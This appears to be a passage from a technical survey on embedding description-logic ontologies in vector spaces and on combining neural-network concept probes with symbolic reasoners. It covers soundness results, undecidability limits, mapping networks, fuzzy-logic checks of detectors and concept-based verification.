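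The same trick makes ELEm unsound. An ontology with the axioms "there are no unicorns" and "Amalthea is a unicorn" is contradictory, but ELEm can satisfy it by giving both the concept and the individual a radius of 0. BoxEL avoids this by representing each individual as a point, which can't be empty.

The table gives Bourgaux and colleagues' results for six of the nine methods. The last column shows whether every consistent ontology has at least one strongly faithful embedding.

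| Method | Language | Sound | Complete | Strongly faithful embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex regions | EL with role hierarchies and inverses | yes | yes | yes, proved without inverses |
| Axis-aligned cones | ALC with limited nesting | yes | yes | yes, proved without roles |
| ELEm (balls) | EL | no | no | no |
| ELBE (boxes) | EL | no | no | no |
| BoxEL (boxes) | EL | yes | no | no |
| Box²EL (boxes) | EL with axioms about roles | no | no | no |

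In 2024, the methods in the first two rows had no working programs, while the other four did, so no program in the comparison was both sound and complete. Researchers use these programs mainly to rank plausible new facts and axioms, and a ranking can be useful without being logically exact. But a user can't assume that whatever holds in an embedding from these programs follows from the ontology.

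The positive result for EL comes from *Strong Faithfulness for ELH Ontology Embeddings* by Lacerda, Ozaki and Guimarães (2023). ELH is EL with axioms that make one role a special case of another, and the proof requires the axioms to be in a standard simple form. It starts from a finite model of the ontology that contains only what the axioms require. Each thing in the model gets a vector of zeros and ones, with a coordinate for every name, every concept, and every combination of a role and another thing. In a model that contains only Rex and his nose n, the vectors are:

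| | is Rex | is a dog | is a mammal | is a nose | has part Rex | has part n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rex | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| n | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A concept's region is the smallest convex region that contains the vectors of its members. It contains no vectors of non-members, because all the vectors are corners of a cube, and a corner never lies between other corners.

This works for role hierarchies and for parts, and it separates the nose from the tail because each has its own coordinate. But an ontology with 100,000 concepts, ten roles and one thing per concept would need about 1.1 million coordinates. The vectors also contain the answers by construction, as in a database table. Lacerda and colleagues mention a later program, FaithEL, that builds on their result.

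Too few dimensions can make strong faithfulness impossible. For example, an ontology of contractors might have the axiom that none is cheap, fast and good, while allowing any two of these together. On a line, convex regions are intervals, and three intervals that overlap in pairs always share a point. An embedding on a line that satisfies the axiom must therefore also rule out one of the pairs. In the plane, three convex regions can overlap in pairs without sharing a common point. In general, such an axiom about k concepts needs k − 1 dimensions, which hardly limits a language model with thousands of dimensions.

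Exact faithfulness is also not always desirable. An embedding in which only the facts that follow from the ontology are true can't predict new ones. Bourgaux and colleagues therefore recommend strong faithfulness for general axioms and weak faithfulness for facts about individuals. An embedding could then predict that Rex likes Fido, but not that dogs are reptiles.

### A limit from undecidability

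All the exact results so far are for description logics. For full first-order logic, there is a simple argument against an exact embedding. Suppose a method had these four properties:

- it accepts any finite set of first-order axioms;
- a program can compute the embedding, which consists of finitely many numbers that a computer can store exactly;
- a statement holds in the embedding if and only if it follows from the axioms;
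- a program can test whether any given statement holds, and it always finishes.

Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every case in first-order logic, whether a statement follows from given axioms. A method with all four properties could do this by computing the embedding and running the test, so no such method can exist. The same holds for SUO-KIF and CycL, since both include first-order logic.

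Dropping any one of the properties avoids the argument's conclusion. EL and ALC restrict the language. Limiting the length or nesting of statements also works for a single ontology, because finitely many statements have a finite table of answers. However, no program can compute the right table for every ontology.

If the numbers could have infinitely many arbitrary digits, a single number would be enough. Its nth digit could be 1 if the nth statement follows and 0 otherwise. But no program could compute that number. A finite embedding with a reliable test can't always be found by luck either. Robinson arithmetic has only seven axioms, but no program can decide which statements follow from them. A finite embedding of it with a reliable test would be such a program, so none exists.

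Given enough time and memory, a complete first-order theorem prover will find a proof if one exists, but it may run forever if none does. SUMO's developers translate the ontology into the languages of provers such as Vampire and E, which have the same limit. Undecidability rules out a test that is always correct and always finishes, whether the test uses symbols or vectors, so it is not a reason to prefer symbols.

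The last way around the theorem is to allow mistakes or the answer "unknown". The theorem sets no minimum error rate for the questions people actually ask, so it doesn't rule out an embedding that answers them correctly 99% of the time. But errors accumulate in long deductions. If each step is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, a chain of 20 steps has no errors only about 82% of the time.

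### Expressing, finding and reasoning

Three claims about an axiom such as "herbivores eat only things that are not animals" are easy to confuse: that a given geometry can't express it, that nobody has found it in a network's activations, and that the network can't reason with it.

What geometry can express depends on the chosen shapes and operations. The complement of a ball isn't convex, so some designs use axis-aligned cones instead and represent negation with the polar cone. A relation represented as a fixed shift can't link a dog to both a nose and a tail, but one represented as a region of pairs can. Most of the impossibility results above therefore apply only to particular designs, such as storing concepts as balls or relations as shifts, which a network doesn't have to use.

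The experiments on language models described so far looked for concepts, is-a links, relations and bindings. Zhang and colleagues came closest to negation when they found that few regions of the form "A but not B" had a clear description. None of these experiments tried to locate a whole rule containing "every" or "only". Such a rule might not have a location, because a network could apply a rule about animals whenever an animal comes up without any activation that represents the rule itself, just as a pocket calculator adds numbers without storing the laws of addition.

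Neither claim implies that a network can't reason with the axiom. An ordinary computer can run the theorem prover Vampire, though nobody expects its chip voltages to contain a convex region for "every". Vampire reasons by reading and rewriting symbols over many steps. A language model can also write down intermediate statements and read them again, so a single activation vector doesn't have to hold the whole deduction.

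Claims about reasoning need to be tested on reasoning tasks. *Neuro-Symbolic RDF and Description Logic Reasoners* (Singh, Bhatia and Mutharaju, 2023) surveys neural systems built to deduce what follows from an ontology, including ontologies in EL and ALC. These systems can succeed or fail at deduction whether or not anyone can interpret their activations.

Writing correct-looking logic is not enough to pass such a test. Thompson and colleagues checked only the grammar of their models' translations and whether the terms existed in SUMO. The formula about the sleeping historian would pass their check, even though it means that every historian is asleep. A better test would give a model the formula and the fact that one historian is awake, and check whether it detects the contradiction.

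## Reading concepts from the network and reasoning outside it

A symbolic reasoner outside the network can apply an ontology's axioms, so the activations don't have to contain them. Classifiers read simple facts from the activations, such as that a picture shows a long train, and the reasoner combines these facts with the axioms, which may contain "not", "only" or "at least two". The activations only have to separate inputs that fall under a concept from inputs that don't. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes concepts as a natural link between learning and reasoning for this reason. The facts could come from neurons labelled by Concept Induction or from propositional probes, but one of the most complete examples uses small classifiers trained for the purpose.

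### Mapping networks

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2021), in *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*, worked with drawings of trains. They trained three convolutional networks on 25,000 pictures each. Each network learned to recognize one type of train (A, B or C) and was right about 99% of the time. The researchers also wrote a description-logic ontology that defines the types. Some of its axioms, in words, are:

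- a train is of type B if and only if it is a passenger train or a long freight train;
- a long freight train is a train that is both long and a freight train;
- a train with at least two freight wagons is a freight train;
- an empty train has an empty wagon and consists only of empty wagons and locomotives.

A mapping network takes the main network's activations and outputs whether a single concept applies. It has either one neuron, which makes it a linear classifier, or three small layers. It needs labelled pictures, here 800 for training and 200 for validation, but training it doesn't change the main network.

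The researchers tried 11 concepts on each main network and chose the four relevant ones that worked best. A concept is relevant if, in some situation, learning that it applies would let a reasoner deduce the network's output. The twelve chosen mapping networks were right 94% to 99.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Irrelevant concepts usually scored lower. For example, no main network's activations revealed whether a train had a car with an open roof, a concept irrelevant to all three types.

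The poor result on open roofs suggests that the mapping networks found the other concepts in the activations. A classifier flexible enough to compute the concepts by itself should have worked for open roofs too. Networks trained on the pictures themselves also typically needed more labelled examples to reach the same accuracy, so the main networks had made the relevant concepts easier to read than they were in the pixels. The mapping network for "empty train" needed only two activations, although the concept's definition contains "only", so a concept defined with a quantifier can be easy to read as a single yes-or-no fact.

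For one picture of a type B train, i1, the mapping networks supplied these facts:

LongTrain(i1), FreightTrain(i1), ¬PassengerTrain(i1)

The reasoner deduces from the first two that i1 is a long freight train and therefore of type B. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite call a minimal set of facts and axioms that entails the output a justification, and an output can have several. They looked for justifications for 1,000 pictures per network. For 85.5% of type A pictures, 94.2% of type B and 90.6% of type C, all the justifications they found rested on correctly read facts. All the pictures showed trains of the type in question, so the test doesn't measure how often the method would justify a wrong answer.

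The reasoner also draws fewer inferences than the ontology would allow. The mapping networks supply facts about a whole picture, so the reasoner can't count freight wagons. Instead, a classifier directly labels the train as a freight train. To use the axiom about "at least two" freight wagons, the method would have to identify each wagon separately.

### Learning rules about parts

Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021), in *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, trained three image networks to distinguish ordinary faces from faces with the eyes, nose and mouth in the wrong places. They estimated the location of each part separately by applying a concept vector at every position of a layer's activation grid. A program then recorded facts such as "A is a nose" and "A is above B".

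There was no ontology with axioms to apply. Instead, a program called Aleph used these facts to learn rules that approximate the network's decisions, an approach known as inductive logic programming. From 50 pictures that the network accepted as faces and 50 that it rejected, Aleph learned this rule for the network VGG16:

A picture shows a face if it contains a nose above a mouth and another part above the nose.

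The rule doesn't name C, but C must be an eye because no other part is left. The rule has variables and relations, so it goes beyond the facts about the whole picture that mapping networks provide.

The learned rules agreed with the three networks on 99.05% to 99.75% of 1,998 test pictures. But the networks were right more than 99% of the time, so any rule that labelled every picture correctly would agree with them about as often, regardless of how the networks worked. Pictures that a network mislabels would be a better test. Rabold and colleagues also warn that the concepts they chose may not be the features the network uses.

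### Checking an object detector with fuzzy logic

In *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) used a rule written in advance, "heads and limbs belong to a person", to find people that two object detectors had missed. The detectors, Mask R-CNN and EfficientDet, mark people but not body parts, so the researchers added small classifiers that detect eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles from the activations. For each pixel, the rule becomes "if this is part of a body, it is part of a person".

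The classifiers output numbers between 0 and 1, which fuzzy logic treats as degrees of truth. In one version, "if a then b" has the truth value

1 − a + ab

If a pixel belongs to an arm to degree 0.9 and to a person to degree 0.2, the rule is true to degree 1 − 0.9 + 0.18 = 0.28. The alarm is the remainder, 0.72. If the detector had found the person with a score of 0.95, the alarm would be 0.045.

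The alarm was a weak guide to which images contained errors. The probability that it ranked an image with a substantial missed area above one without was about 0.70 for EfficientDet and 0.63 for Mask R-CNN, where 0.5 is chance. With two-valued logic, the figures were 0.68 and 0.62, so degrees of truth added little. Schwalbe and colleagues report that the alarm could find at least 98% of EfficientDet's faulty images with a precision of 60%. But judging by their F-scores, nearly 60% of EfficientDet's images were probably faulty, in which case flagging every image would do about as well. A stricter setting may be more useful, since at least 95% of its alarms were correct, though it found only about one faulty image in ten.

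Some alarms occur because the rule has exceptions. The researchers inspected the worst violations and found that Mask R-CNN seemed to confuse human features with those of animals and puppets. A puppet's arm doesn't belong to a person, so the detector can be right not to mark a person. An ontology would need to state the exception or treat the rule as true only by default.

### Proving a rule for a region of inputs

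These checks apply to individual pictures. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, try to prove that a rule holds for every input in a region. Their specification language, Con_spec, has two kinds of basic statement:

- con₁ > con₂: the input shows the first concept more strongly than the second;
- predict(c): the network assigns the input to class c.

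"Not", "and" and "or" combine such statements, and "if … then" can be defined from them. For example,

predict(truck) → wheels > ears

means that whenever the network's answer is "truck", wheels are more strongly present than ears. The language has no relations between parts, and its only "every" is the requirement that the statement hold throughout the region.

A concept's strength is the cosine between an image's vector and a CLIP text vector, averaged over captions such as "a photo of a metallic object". The network under test was ResNet18, whose activations lie in a different space from CLIP's. Mangal and colleagues therefore fitted a linear map that turns ResNet18's activation w into an approximation of CLIP's vector for the same image:

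z = Mw + d

The statement "wheels > ears" then means cos(z, wheels) > cos(z, ears). The length of z cancels, so if both concept vectors have length 1, the condition is z · wheels > z · ears. This condition and ResNet18's last layer are both linear, so a standard solver can search the region for a counterexample. A counterexample is an activation that the network classifies as a truck but for which "ears" is at least as strong as "wheels". If there is none, the solver has proved the rule for that region.

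In a two-dimensional example, let z = w, wheels = (1, 0) and ears = (0, 1), and suppose the network outputs "truck" when 2w₁ ≥ w₂. Three pictures of trucks have the activations (2, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 3), so "wheels" exceeds "ears" in all three, as the rule requires. Mangal and colleagues define a region by the lowest and highest values of each coordinate, here a box with w₁ from 2 to 4 and w₂ from 1 to 3. The solver finds the corner (2, 3), which the network classifies as a truck because 4 ≥ 3, but where "ears" exceeds "wheels". The rule therefore fails in the box even though it holds for every picture used to define the box.

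ResNet18's activations have 512 coordinates, so a box has up to 2^512 corners, and hardly any of them correspond to a real image. Mangal and colleagues tested only comparisons that held on more than 95% of training images, but could prove them only in small regions. For trucks and cars, they divided the images into 21 smaller boxes according to which neurons were active. Different rules held in different boxes, and all the rules held in three boxes that each contained a single input. The method can prove statements about a large network within seconds, but a useful proof needs a region that excludes unrealistic activations, and nobody knows how to define one exactly.

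Any proof also depends on CLIP's concept vectors and the fitted map. In one case, ResNet18 misclassified a plane as a ship, while CLIP classified it correctly. When the researchers converted ResNet18's activation into CLIP's space, CLIP's classifier also labeled it a ship. They count this as a failure to align the two spaces. For checking ResNet18, however, it is arguably the right result, because the converted vector should preserve ResNet18's error.

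### Translating text into SUMO

A reasoner can also take its input from a language model's text. A program can translate the text directly into SUO-KIF, a rich language that can express rules such as "Every dog has a nose". SUMO's software can then pass the result to a theorem prover such as Vampire.

But the translation links SUMO to the model's words, not its activations. When a prompt led GPT-J to name Oslo as the capital of England, a linear map could often still recover the correct answer from the activations, but a prover working from the text would receive Oslo.

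The translation itself is also difficult because it has to use SUMO's own terms. *Decoupling Formal and Natural Language Token Embeddings in Fine-Tuned Models* gives the example "The money changes hands", for which the right term is `ChangeOfPossession`, one of about 20,000. Models sometimes invent terms that sound right, such as `BatAnimal` when SUMO's term is `BatMammal`. Thompson and colleagues trained their models on about 6 million sentence-formula pairs generated from templates.

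Flan-T5 was also tested on 100 sentences drawn at random from policy documents. With random letters in place of SUMO's names, 62% of its translations had correct syntax and only genuine terms, up from 4% with the original names but slightly below the 70% it reached on the standard set. Syntax was correct in 85% of the translations, and the terms were genuine in 74%. More than a third of the formulas would be unusable before anyone checked their meaning. These results are from 2025, and Flan-T5 is a small model from 2022, so current models may do considerably better.

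### How reading errors add up

Whether the facts come from activations or from text, an ordinary reasoner treats all of them as true. Suppose a conclusion depends on five facts, each of which is read correctly 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the probability that all five are right is

0.9⁵ = 0.59

With 20 facts, the chance that all of them are right is 12%. For five facts to all be right 90% of the time, each one has to be right about 98% of the time.

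Errors within one network are often not independent, since a blurred picture can cause several classifiers to err at once. If five classifiers are each right 90% of the time, all five could be right together as often as 90% of the time, if their errors always coincide, or as rarely as 50%, if no two ever do. The accuracy of the whole system therefore has to be measured separately, as de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite did for their justifications.

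A wrong fact may do no harm if the conclusion also follows from other facts. But it can make the set of facts contradictory. If one mapping network outputs "empty train" and another outputs "passenger car", the facts conflict with the train ontology. In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so the reasoner could "prove" that the train is any type. The contradiction does reveal that something is wrong. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite suggest removing as few facts as possible to restore consistency, but they did not test this.

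Another option is to keep the classifiers' uncertainty. *DeepSWIP* (2026) describes a way to give a logic program the network's probabilities instead of yes-or-no facts. If a train is long with probability 0.9 and a freight train with probability 0.8, and the two are independent, it is a long freight train with probability 0.72. A user would see that the conclusion is uncertain. The symbolic part of the calculation is exact given the network's probabilities, but if the network is overconfident, the conclusion will be too.

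### Whether a valid proof explains the network

The proof that picture i1 shows a type B train establishes that the network's output follows from the facts and axioms, but not that the network reached its output in the same way. The network might have relied on some other feature of the picture, even though its activations contained the facts about length and freight.

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite accept this and describe their justifications as plausible accounts of how a network might have reached its result. They compare them to the reasons people give when asked to explain a choice they made without much thought. They also point out that one can describe the same geometric figure in Cartesian or polar coordinates, even if neither matches how a person pictured it.

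The comparison with coordinates overstates how interchangeable explanations are. Two coordinate systems describe the same figure exactly, but two explanations of an output can imply different answers for a changed picture. Removing the freight wagons should change the network's answer if it responds to length and freight, but may make no difference if it responds to something in the background. A valid proof from correct facts may satisfy a user who only wants to check the answer, but an engineer who wants to predict the network's failures needs to know which explanation is right.

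Ferreira, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Looking Inside the Black-Box*, learned logical theories of a network's behavior from observations of the concepts read from it. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2025), in *On Modifying the Perception of a Neural Network*, say that such theories mostly capture correlations. They therefore changed the activations themselves.

For each concept, they looked for neurons whose activations clearly separated pictures with the concept from pictures without it. They then set these neurons to the values they typically take when the concept is present or absent, and used the ontology to predict whether the output should change. In the network for type A, they changed only 11 to 21 of about 2 million neurons per concept. The output behaved as predicted in 91% to 100% of cases, including cases where it should have stayed the same. Compared with a proof alone,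 this is much better evidence that the concepts affect the network's decisions as the ontology describes.

The method also worked on photographs. Covering the faces of Rhodesian ridgebacks reduced a network's accuracy on that dog breed from 70% to 36%. Activating the neurons for the breed's face raised accuracy to 64%, although the faces were still covered.

In the train network, however, one of the ontology's consequences held in only one direction. According to the ontology, no empty train has a passenger car. When the researchers activated "empty train" for 1,000 trains with passenger cars, the mapping network for "passenger car" switched from yes to no in 95.6% of cases. When they activated "passenger car" for 1,000 empty trains, the mapping network for "empty train" switched from yes to no in only 2%. The location of the neurons may account for some of this difference, because changing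 a neuron can't affect earlier layers. But if the result reflects what the network learned, a valid proof that uses the presence of a passenger car to show that a train isn't empty would describe a step the network doesn't perform.
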